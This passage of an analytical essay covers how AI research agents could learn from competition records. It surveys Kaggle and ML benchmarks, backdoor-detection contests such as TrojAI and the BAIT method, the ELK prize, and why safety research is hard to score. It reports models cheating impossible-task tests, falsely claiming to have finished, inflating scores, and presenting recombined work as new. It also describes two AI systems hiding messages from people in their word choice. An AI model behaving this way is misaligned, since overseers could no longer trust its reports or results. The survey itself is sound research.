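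Singh and colleagues also argued that the companies with the most models in the ranking benefit from seeing visitors' questions. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, a model won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, when trained without data from the ranking, and 49.9% when such data made up 70% of one stage of training. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but some benefit is still plausible because practice on typical questions usually helps.

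### The case for competitions

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper by Kaggle staff, argues that competitions are the best available way to test AI systems, mainly because leakage and contamination are the hardest problems in evaluating generative AI and competition organisers have the most experience in preventing them. Prize money gives entrants a reason to look for leaks, so organisers have had to learn to close them.

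Kaggle's staff stand to benefit from this conclusion, but their argument is good. A new contest can use problems that no model has seen, test all entrants at the same time and run their programs without internet access. Ordinary benchmarks for agents often lack these protections. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks and found many high scores that came from public solutions or flaws in the grading.

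The protection lasts only while the contest is running. Once Kaggle reveals the results and the winners explain their methods, later models can learn both in pretraining. Developers who reuse an old contest also have to rebuild its test set, which can introduce new leaks, as happened with a few MLE-bench tasks. Published solutions show models how to do the task, which makes them useful as worked examples but spoils the contest as a test, so a field that wants both examples and tests needs a steady supply of new contests.

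### What the record leaves out

Kaggle's archive contains scores for millions of failed attempts, but usually not the code or the reasons behind them. Researchers could trace only about one public notebook for every 45 submissions. Entrants tend to share code that worked. A writeup may mention a few ideas that failed, as the Jigsaw team's slides did, but an agent that reads only winning solutions can't tell which other approaches people tried first, and may waste time on them.

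The record also begins after the organisers have made some of the most important decisions. Before the Jigsaw contest opened, they had defined the task, collected and labelled comments, and chosen a metric that depends only on the order of the predictions. A moderator also needs a threshold for removing comments, and a program could win the contest without helping to set one. The contest page gives the final metric but not the alternatives the organisers rejected, so an agent can learn from it how to raise a score but not how to choose a metric.

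Winning programs can also be slow. The Jigsaw team's seven models took nearly eight times as long to run as one of them did alone, and scored only 0.02 higher. Few companies would accept that slowdown for so small an improvement, but in a contest the improvement can decide who wins a medal. An agent that learns from medals will learn to combine models whenever the time limit allows.

A win also doesn't show which part of a program was responsible. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report on three early contests, warns that a contest is not a controlled experiment. The winner may have used a better method, tuned an ordinary one more carefully or had more computing power. But according to the report, contests also have an advantage over research papers. Researchers have a reason to promote methods they invented, while contest entrants use whatever they think will win. Contests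 can therefore draw attention to good methods that researchers have neglected.

### Old notebooks often fail

Much of the published code no longer works. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* describes an attempt to run 12,106 Kaggle notebooks in a current software environment. Only 3,171 of them (26%) reproduced their original results:

| Result | Notebooks |
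|---|---|
| Reproduced the score without errors | 1,271 |
| Reproduced the score despite an error | 1,900 |
| Ran without errors but didn't reproduce the score | 636 |
| Had an error and didn't reproduce the score | 8,002 |
| Timed out or saved no output | 297 |

The true figure may be slightly higher, because the team graded the notebooks with MLE-bench's rebuilt test sets, and some correct programs may have scored differently than they did on Kaggle. But this can't explain most of the failures, because 6,536 of the notebooks with errors produced no predictions file.

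Most of these notebooks probably worked when their writers saved them. *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* (2024) found saved error messages in only 2.61% of Kaggle notebooks, compared with 10.67% of those on GitHub. In the newer test, 82% of the Kaggle notebooks produced errors. The two samples differ, and people often fix errors before they publish, but the most likely explanation is that the software libraries have changed since the notebooks were saved.

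Code on GitHub has the same problem. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) found that more than 81.5% of 42,546 popular notebooks there wouldn't run as published. It concluded that most of the broken ones could be repaired, for example by supplying a missing input file. An earlier study, cited in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), also compared outputs and found that 24% of notebooks ran but only 4% gave the same output as before.

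A model can still learn a method by reading a broken notebook. But unless the code can be rerun, nobody can be sure that it produced the score beside it, or remove parts one at a time to find out which mattered. Developers who want to do either have to repair much of the competition record first.

### From engineering to research

Most Kaggle contests reward the skilled use of known methods, but research also requires new ones. In *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried to test the ability to develop new methods, using seven contests from research conferences. They chose recent problems that had public data and grading code, and that neither standard methods nor a brute-force search for better settings would solve. The tasks include predicting rainfall from satellite data, merging several language models into one, and making an image model forget some of its training data.

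Each agent started with working code for a simple baseline method. Its score was the share of the gap it closed between this baseline and the best human entry.

The best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model from late 2024, closed 9.3% of the gap on average. About two thirds of that average came from the rainfall task, where it closed 43.1%. It averaged 3.7% on the other six tasks, even though Zhang and colleagues counted only the best of eight attempts at each task. Some agents did worse than the baseline they started from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −94.7% on the forgetting task because it treated removing the unwanted data and keeping the useful knowledge as separate goals.

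Giving GPT-4o ideas from the top human entries didn't help. It closed 5.4% of the gap without them and 3.5% with them. With ideas from another AI system it closed 7.1%, but differences this small on seven tasks could easily be due to chance. All these models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a record of how early agents performed.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger test, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent must improve one component of a system, such as the rule for training a model, without changing the rest. Agents can't raise their scores by using a much bigger model, because the grader rejects models over a size limit. They must also do well in at least three settings, such as different data sets, so a trick that works in only one isn't enough.

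For each measurement, the worst of the existing human methods scores 0 and the best usually scores 50. The best human method for each task averaged 42.6 overall. This is below 50 because one method may win in one setting and another elsewhere. The agents' averages were lower:

| Model | First attempt | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
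| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

The agents had the complete code of the human methods, so they could have scored about 42.6 by submitting the best one unchanged. But the instructions asked for a new method and allowed only three tests per task. The gap therefore shows how hard it was to invent something better in so few tests, not that the agents couldn't use the code they had. When Lyu and colleagues asked for ordinary tuning instead, the weaker models improved, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as before.

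More searching brought back overfitting. Lyu and colleagues ran two intensive search methods that had access to results from two of a task's three settings. Scores held steady or rose in those two settings but fell in the hidden third. Four of the five agents also did worse when they could divide a fixed amount of computing between small trial models and larger ones, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as new.

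Newer models score higher. *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the Chinese model of that name, gives results for MLS-Bench-Lite, a set of 30 of the harder tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.9, Kimi K3 48.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46.2, compared with 35.5 for GPT-5.5. The description doesn't give a human average for these 30 tasks, so 49.9 isn't directly comparable with 42.6. But a score near 50 means a model is roughly level with the best existing methods, so the strongest models have probably caught up with the human methods in this test, although matching a known method's score doesn't require a new idea.

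## Does safety research have a comparable record?

Safety research has contests, prizes and leaderboards, but far fewer than machine learning engineering. Most of those that work like Kaggle are about finding backdoors in models. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a coloured patch in a picture. The *TrojAI* page of IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, gives the example of a program that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

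### Scores for models and scores for solutions

Safety researchers publish many scores, but most of them are for models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 that test whether agents behave safely. Such a benchmark puts several models in the same situations and measures how often each one does something harmful. A research agent could learn from the results that one model follows malicious instructions more often than another, but not how to build the safer one.

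The team ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found that the rankings barely matched. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), they scored 0.10, which is no better than chance.

Worked examples come from rankings of solutions, where entrants submit methods for the same research problem and a grader scores each one. Only some safety records are rankings of solutions.

### The inventory

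The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS 2022 conference, worked much like a Kaggle contest. It had four tracks in the first round and one in the final (Mazeika, 2023). In three of the first-round tracks, entrants received neural networks and had to predict which ones had trojans, predict what wrong answer each trojan would cause, or reconstruct the trigger. In the fourth, they trained their own trojans and earned points if detectors missed them. The final tested entrants' detectors on networks trained with the winning method from the fourth track.

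Entrants could practise against a public leaderboard for three months. For the final ranking in the detection track, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) used hidden labels and allowed only five submissions, which left little room for overfitting. The page for the trigger track, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, lists a reward of $50,000. In *Primary Round Concluded*, mmazeika (2022), one of the organisers, reported that many teams had beaten the best existing methods.

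A second challenge in 2023 moved to language models. One track was on trojans and the other on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave. People checked the leading attacks by hand, and the scores they gave decided the order of the top ten (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*).

The SaTML conference on secure machine learning held two more backdoor contests in 2024. In one, entrants searched for the triggers in five language models, and another model scored how harmful the output became when a suspected trigger was present. In the other, the CNN interpretability competition, entrants designed ways to show people the triggers an image model had learned. Paid volunteers graded the entries by trying to identify each trigger from the pictures.

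Several contests reward attacks alone. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public arenas where people try to make AI models break stated rules, and it scores them by how many rules they break on how many models. In 2025, Kaggle held a red-teaming challenge with a $500,000 prize fund for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. A panel of experts judged written reports of newly discovered flaws. The winning entries in both contests show where models fail, but a researcher who wants to prevent those failures still has to invent the defence.

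Standing leaderboards have no deadline. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy on pictures that a standard set of attacks has slightly altered. Each classifier usually represents a training method that its developers describe in a paper, so the leaderboard also ranks solutions. HarmBench compares both attacks on language models and the models themselves by how often an attack produces harmful behaviour from a fixed list.

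Two other benchmarks cover interpretability. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests methods for finding the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to interpret. Its developers released more than 200 autoencoders for comparison.

Finally, some prizes reward contributions that don't solve a fixed task. The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for data sets on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It awarded 11 third prizes and no first or second prizes. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks and awarded three first prizes of $50,000 and five smaller ones. The ELK prize paid for written ideas about how to make models honest.

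This table applies the four-part test to each record:

| Record | Defined task | Trusted grader | Ranked human results | Published solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | yes | yes, on hidden models | yes, but few teams | from some teams |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | yes | yes, on hidden answers | yes | an analysis; code varies |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | yes | yes, with human checks on attacks | yes | code varies |
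| SaTML backdoor contest | yes | yes, a scoring model | yes | a report; code varies |
| CNN interpretability competition | yes | volunteers' answers | yes, but few entries | a report |
| RobustBench | yes | yes, standard attacks | yes, by paper | papers and many models |
| HarmBench | yes | a classifier | yes, by method | code for the attacks tested |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | yes | yes | yes, by method | code varies |
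| SAEBench | yes | several separate measures | yes, by method | yes |
| Gray Swan arenas | yes | AI and human judges | yes | mostly withheld |
| Kaggle red-teaming challenge | partly | expert panel | winners only | writeups |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | partly | tests plus reviewers | prize level only | winning data sets |
| ELK prize | partly | its organisers | prize amount only | summaries |
| SafeBench | no | expert panel | prize level only | winning benchmarks |

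Most of the contests with clear tasks have usable graders. The entries in the last column are weaker, as they are for NeurIPS contests in general. Safety researchers sometimes also have good reason to withhold solutions, since a public collection of successful attacks would help attackers as well as defenders.

A lack of prize money doesn't explain why there are so few contests. The Kaggle red-teaming challenge offered five times as much as the Jigsaw contest on Reddit comments, and the ELK prize paid out more than twice as much. But both prizes paid for reports and ideas, which people had to read and judge one by one.

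### TrojAI, the closest match to Kaggle

TrojAI is the largest safety contest in the table. IARPA announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. It paid four main contractors to compete, while NIST, the American standards agency, ran the tests with several other laboratories. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how a detection round worked:

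1. The test team trained a set of models, about half of them with trojans, and divided them into training, test and holdout sets.
2. It published the training models so that entrants could develop detectors.
3. Each team wrote a program that takes a model and outputs the probability that it has a trojan.
4. NIST ran the program on the test models, without internet access, and posted the score. Teams could submit about once every 12 hours.
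5. NIST used the holdout models to check whether teams had overfitted the test set.

Each example in the data is a whole trained model. The test team made 19,264 models across 27 data sets, which take up about 3.3 terabytes. Some models recognised street signs, while others analysed text, detected malicious software or moved through simple games. The last rounds used language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

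The first large round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models, while the first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12. Larger models cost more to make, but Reese and colleagues also reduced the training sets on purpose, because a buyer who wants to check one suspicious model won't have hundreds of labelled examples to compare it with.

### A scoring rule that had to change

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is the same as the log loss in the iceberg contest. For one model, it is:

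loss = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan has a loss of 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it a 100% chance has an infinite loss, although a user would reject the model in either case. Teams learned to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1 and spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities of detectors that were already fairly accurate.

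NIST eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions, so teams no longer needed these adjustments.

Unlike a Kaggle contest page, the final report gives the reasons for the change, so an agent could learn something from it about designing a grader.

### Two ways to find a trojan

The winning detectors mostly used one of two approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for unusual patterns in the numbers inside a model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average, spread and largest value, then trained an ordinary classifier on them to tell clean models from those with trojans.

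This makes the problem much like a standard Kaggle contest, with one row per model and one column per statistic. An agent that has learned from Kaggle should already know many of the methods it needs, if it thinks to represent the problem this way.

Trigger inversion instead searches for an input that activates the trojan. Purdue University's ODSCAN, for example, looks for trojans in models that locate objects in pictures. It picks pairs of objects that the model might confuse, then adjusts a patch's shape and appearance until it makes the model mistake one object for the other. It also checks how reliably the patch works, because unusual patches cause many clean models to make mistakes too.

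Here are the AUC scores that Reese and colleagues report for the two approaches in some of the same rounds:

| Models to check | Date | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object locators | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game players | July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game players, varied settings | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malicious app detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
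| Network attack detectors | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis did well in several rounds and was usually quick. It tends to work less well on large models, where small changes to many weights can add up to a trojan. Trigger inversion needs more computing power but became the stronger approach as models grew. Neither was reliable for network attack detectors, so the record also shows where the winning methods fail.

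### The winning method for language models

A Purdue team won the April 2024 round with BAIT, which scored an AUC of 1.00. The attacker had trained each backdoored model to answer a secret phrase with a fixed sentence. BAIT looks for that sentence without trying to find the phrase.

It can do this because of a side effect of the attacker's training. After seeing the planted sentence many times, the model tends to complete it as soon as it sees the first word, even if the secret phrase is missing. BAIT works roughly as follows:

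1. It takes a batch of ordinary prompts and adds the same token to the end of each.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts and keeps the most likely continuations.
3. It adds these and repeats the process until it has a whole sentence.
4. It does this with every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word.
5. It reports a backdoor if the best sentence scores above 0.9, which requires the model to be confident of the continuation whatever the prompt was about.

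In one of its own experiments, the team planted the sentence "Michael! He is the best!" An ordinary model might continue "Michael" in many ways, depending on the prompt, so no continuation has a high average probability. A backdoored model gives a high probability to the same few words whether the question is about cooking or history.

BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 across 125 language models, most of which the team had made itself. Five older search methods, which the team adapted to the task, averaged 0.61. In the contest, BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, without further tuning.

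The perfect contest score is less impressive than it looks because the test set had only 12 models and four teams scored 1.00. The trojans were also unusually easy to find, because both the trigger and the response were fixed text. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would complete the phrase when given just "mercury".

The test team later tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about the same as guessing. Weak triggers had much less effect on detectors from an earlier round on question answering, whose median loss was less than 0.05 AUC.

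The organisers responded by making the October 2024 round harder. They trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The models made up new advertisements to suit the question, so there was no fixed sentence to find.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is nevertheless an excellent worked example. It provides the code, 91 models to try it on, a record of which ones have backdoors, and a program that calculates the scores. An agent could run the method, change one step and see whether detection improved. Few other safety results come with all of this.

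### Removing trojans

Two later rounds asked teams to repair models as well as detect trojans. The score, called fidelity, rewards a repair for stopping the trigger and penalises it for damaging the model:

fidelity = (fall in trigger success ÷ original trigger success) × (new accuracy ÷ old accuracy)

Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time before the repair and 30% afterwards, while the model's normal accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. The repair has removed two thirds of the trigger's effect and kept 95% of the accuracy, so its fidelity, the product of the two, is 0.63. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so a team that leaves the model unchanged gets a fidelity of 1.

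Repair proved much harder than detection. The language-model round used a general knowledge test in place of accuracy. In a published snapshot of that round's leaderboard, the leading entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs. An entry with the same name as NIST's example code scored 0.45, so the leading entry was only slightly ahead of what was probably a simple baseline.

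### What TrojAI's record provides

TrojAI is more open than Kaggle with its test sets. When the first full round ended, NIST promised in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) to publish both the test and holdout models. With these, researchers can grade a new detector on the original test instead of rebuilding the test from training data, as MLE-bench had to. NIST has also released thousands of spare models, though its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that some are of poor quality.

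It is less open about entrants' programs. NIST received a working copy of every detector, but its *License* provides only for NIST staff to use them in internal, unpublished experiments. Other people can see the scores but get the code only if a team releases it, as the BAIT team did.

The test team used the programs it had collected to compare detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout models from one image round. Some detectors had overfitted the training models. Test scores weren't noticeably better than holdout scores, so teams didn't seem to have overfitted the leaderboard, which agrees with what Roelofs and colleagues found on Kaggle.

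The team tested the detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, and several that did well in their own round did poorly elsewhere. Some teams' later detectors worked on a wider range of models, probably because the teams had seen more kinds of trojan by then. NIST's *Results* cautions that a detector's score on one data set doesn't show how good it is in general. An agent that copied the winner of one round might therefore start with the wrong method for the next.

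Participation was also low. IARPA invited outside researchers to enter, and IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* says the data sets were available to everyone. But Reese and colleagues acknowledge they had hoped for more involvement from the research community. The leaderboard for repairing language models listed seven entries, too few for medal cut-offs like Kaggle's to mean much, while the Jigsaw contest on Kaggle attracted more than 2,000.

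### The ELK prize, judged by people

The ELK prize, run in early 2022 by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows what a record looks like when no program grades the entries. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", and ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the aim as getting models to answer straightforward questions honestly when they know the answer.

ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the video would think it was still there. ARC wants a way to train the system to report the theft.

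People have to provide the correct answers for training, and they can do so only in cases they understand. In those cases, a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe. Both get perfect training scores, so researchers can't tell from the scores which kind they have trained.

Entrants proposed training methods in writing, and ARC looked for a counterexample to each one, meaning a possible case in which a model trained by that method would give a clearly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. The case didn't have to be likely, because ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case. ARC had already found a counterexample to every method it had thought of.

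One group of winning proposals would train the system to give answers that are useful to a second AI system. If the second system needs to know where the diamond is, honest answers should help it more than answers based on what a person would believe. The counterexample is that the two systems could develop a code. The first could then give answers that mislead people while hiding the truth in its word choice for the second to read.

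The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries in two batches. In the first, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. A copy of that announcement notes that Holden Karnofsky would have won another $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

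These amounts are the closest thing the contest has to scores. They show roughly which ideas ARC found most valuable, but no winner had solved the problem, and a $20,000 proposal wasn't necessarily closer to a solution than a $10,000 one.

Entrants also found it hard to tell whether an idea qualified. One sent ARC two short proposals and was told that existing counterexamples probably covered them. The entrant then posted both in a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals* and asked ARC to explain why they didn't count. A Kaggle entrant with a similar doubt could submit the program and get a score the same day.

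An agent could still learn how to criticise a training method from the ELK record, which pairs proposals with the counterexamples that defeat them. With enough of these pairs, it might avoid repeating known mistakes. But it couldn't hill-climb, because it would have no reliable way to tell whether its next proposal was better than its last.

Human judging also limits how large such a record can grow. The AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest for written work, ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano increased the total award from $5,000 to $15,000 because the first round was so popular (*Announcement*). But entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to a history of the prize on the forum LessWrong. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took them to run the contest.

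### How much of safety research is covered?

TrojAI's 27 data sets, the seven tracks of the two Trojan Detection Challenges and the SaTML search for triggers add up to 35 safety tasks with hidden answers or automatic scoring. The Kaggle archive has 460 competitions that could award medals, about 13 times as many. The safety tasks are also much less varied. All but one concern backdoors, and many TrojAI rounds are variations on earlier ones.

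Backdoors are popular with competition organisers because organisers plant the trojans themselves, so they know the correct answers and can score any number of entries automatically.

To see what is missing, it helps to compare the inventory with a list of what safety researchers work on. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links by research topic. This table matches some of its topics, and a few related ones, with the closest record:

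| Topic | Closest record |
|---|---|
| Backdoors | TrojAI and several contests |
| Resistance to altered images | RobustBench |
| Attacks on language models and agents | HarmBench, Gray Swan, Kaggle red teaming |
| Interpretability | two leaderboards and the CNN contest |
| Removing knowledge from a model | a 2023 NeurIPS contest, aimed at privacy |
| Getting models to report what they know | the ELK prize, judged by people |
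| Training models to behave well | none in the inventory |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | none in the inventory |
| Using AI systems to supervise one another | none in the inventory |

Kaggle's Jigsaw contests also cover some content moderation, which is a safety problem in the everyday sense. They help websites find abusive comments but offer little to researchers trying to stop models from deceiving users.

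The gaps don't reflect a lack of interest in these topics. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model's behaviour through training and similar methods, and that between 10 and 50 work on removing knowledge from models. Knowledge removal has had a contest with ranked entries, but the inventory has nothing similar for iterative alignment.

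Much of the work on these topics is public, so agents have papers and sometimes code to read. One example is inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask a model to misbehave in mild ways during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. Arb Research lists four papers on the technique from 2025. An agent could read all four, but it would find no shared contest that ranks the different versions of the method on the same hidden test.

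## Why is so much safety research hard to score?

The organisers of backdoor contests know the right answers because they plant the backdoors themselves. Most safety problems have no such answer key. For some, nobody can reliably say what the right answer is. For others, experts disagree about which work is good. Where a score exists, it may measure something other than safety.

### No accepted right answer

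The clearest case is the problem behind the ELK prize. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses "direct translator" for a system that reports what the AI knows about the diamond, and "human simulator" for one that reports what a person watching the video would believe.

The two differ only when the video misleads people, so a contest to build the direct translator would need correctly labeled cases of that kind. Anyone who could label them reliably would already have a way to find out what the AI knows, which is what the contest is meant to produce.

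Easier test cases don't solve the problem and can make it worse. With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator would tie. But suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong. The direct translator agrees with 990 of the labels. The human simulator makes the same mistakes as the people, so it agrees with all 1,000, and the grader ranks the wrong system first.

Organisers could stage thefts that fool viewers and keep a record of what really happened, much as they plant backdoors. This would give some correct labels, but only for tricks that people had thought of. Christiano and colleagues worry mainly about plans too complicated for people to follow.

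Deception detectors are also hard to score, because testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field doesn't yet have such examples. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to make somebody believe something false to achieve a goal. A bluffing poker player does this, while an opossum playing dead misleads by instinct. A detector that works on one kind of deception may miss the other.

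A model's behaviour often doesn't show whether the model is being deliberately deceptive. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities but penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language. The model may have been hiding its reasons deliberately, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsh wording, and nobody can label the example without knowing which.

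Other examples are ambiguous because researchers asked the model to play a deceptive character, or because the prompt may have changed what the model believes, which would make its false statement an honest mistake. Training a model to deceive is the nearest equivalent to planting a backdoor, but the model may learn only a reflex. Smith and colleagues say that reading a model's written reasoning is a sound way to label examples for now, but may not work on future models. They consider these workarounds useful but insufficient.

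Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, has a partial solution to the problem. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. To score the method, researchers must know which answer was right, so they can use questions that experts can answer but the person judging can't. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests testing whether physicists who don't know string theory can use AI to reproduce recent string theory results that were missing from its training data.

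Tests like this could support a leaderboard. But because they rely on known answers, they don't directly measure how well a method works when nobody knows the answer, which is when people will most need it.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Without an answer key, people have to judge the research themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that this is dangerous when AI agents do the research, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

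Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't specify exactly what makes something a bus. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. One possible example is predicting from laboratory tests how a powerful model will behave after release. Developers can't safely check such predictions by putting the model in dangerous situations.

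The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers train agents on human approval, so the agents learn to produce research that looks right to reviewers.
2. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are mostly those that reviewers don't notice.
3. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
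4. Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
5. In most fields, later experiments expose the mistakes. In alignment, the mistake may come to light only after developers have released a dangerous model.

Models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Those cases were easy to catch because the developers knew the tasks were impossible. In Epoch AI's experiment, which was closer to real research, reviewers needed the agents' working notes to spot the inflated scores.

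Correct results can also together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that each study would always clear a model that isn't scheming and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the chance of scheming was 50% to begin with and the studies are independent, ten studies that clear the model reduce it to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would clear any model, the chance of scheming is still about 17%. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same training.

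Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many mistakes get past reviewers in human and AI research, so their claim that AI research will be worse is a prediction. The fifth step applies mainly to the final judgment that a powerful new model is safe, where the argument is strong. It applies less to ordinary experiments on today's models, which researchers can usually repeat safely.

### Experts disagree

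Human judgment could still be a reasonable grader if experts mostly agreed. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. TASTE is a benchmark in which a model has to predict which of two research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The team built it in August 2026 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic:

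1. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 93 human-written proposals and had it work out what questions might have motivated them. They discarded the poor questions, added some of their own and kept 45.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals in response to these questions.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, working alone, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
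4. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone could revise their scores.
5. The team compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

This table shows how often they agreed about proposals written for the same question:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
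|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% or so expected from guessing. The headline rise to 68% compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterwards. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, but it seemed to help when people were confident. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way.

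Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work, which are problems discussion can fix. But careful reading won't settle the 23% of disagreements that were about how experiments would turn out or how future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that were about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

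### Why 68% became 77%

The final benchmark uses only pairs of proposals with a clear preference, meaning that one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that qualified. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimates that other researchers agree with the chosen preferences 77% of the time.

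That is higher than 68% mainly because the team had excluded pairs of proposals with close scores. The 68% includes pairs whose scores differed by only one point. When the team required a gap of two points, agreement about proposals for the same question rose from 68% to 83%, although this left only 19 comparisons.

The calculation also differs, because in 74 of the 92 pairs the proposals answer different questions, so often no other researcher scored both. For each proposal, the team therefore randomly picks one of the two scores from people who hadn't discussed it with the researcher behind the benchmark's answer. Suppose one proposal's two scores are 4 and 2, and the other's are 3 and 1. Three of the four possible draws favour the first proposal, so if the benchmark also favours it, the estimated agreement for that pair is 75%. The more usual method, which compares only people who scored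 both proposals, gives 83% agreement overall but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

### How well models predict experts' preferences

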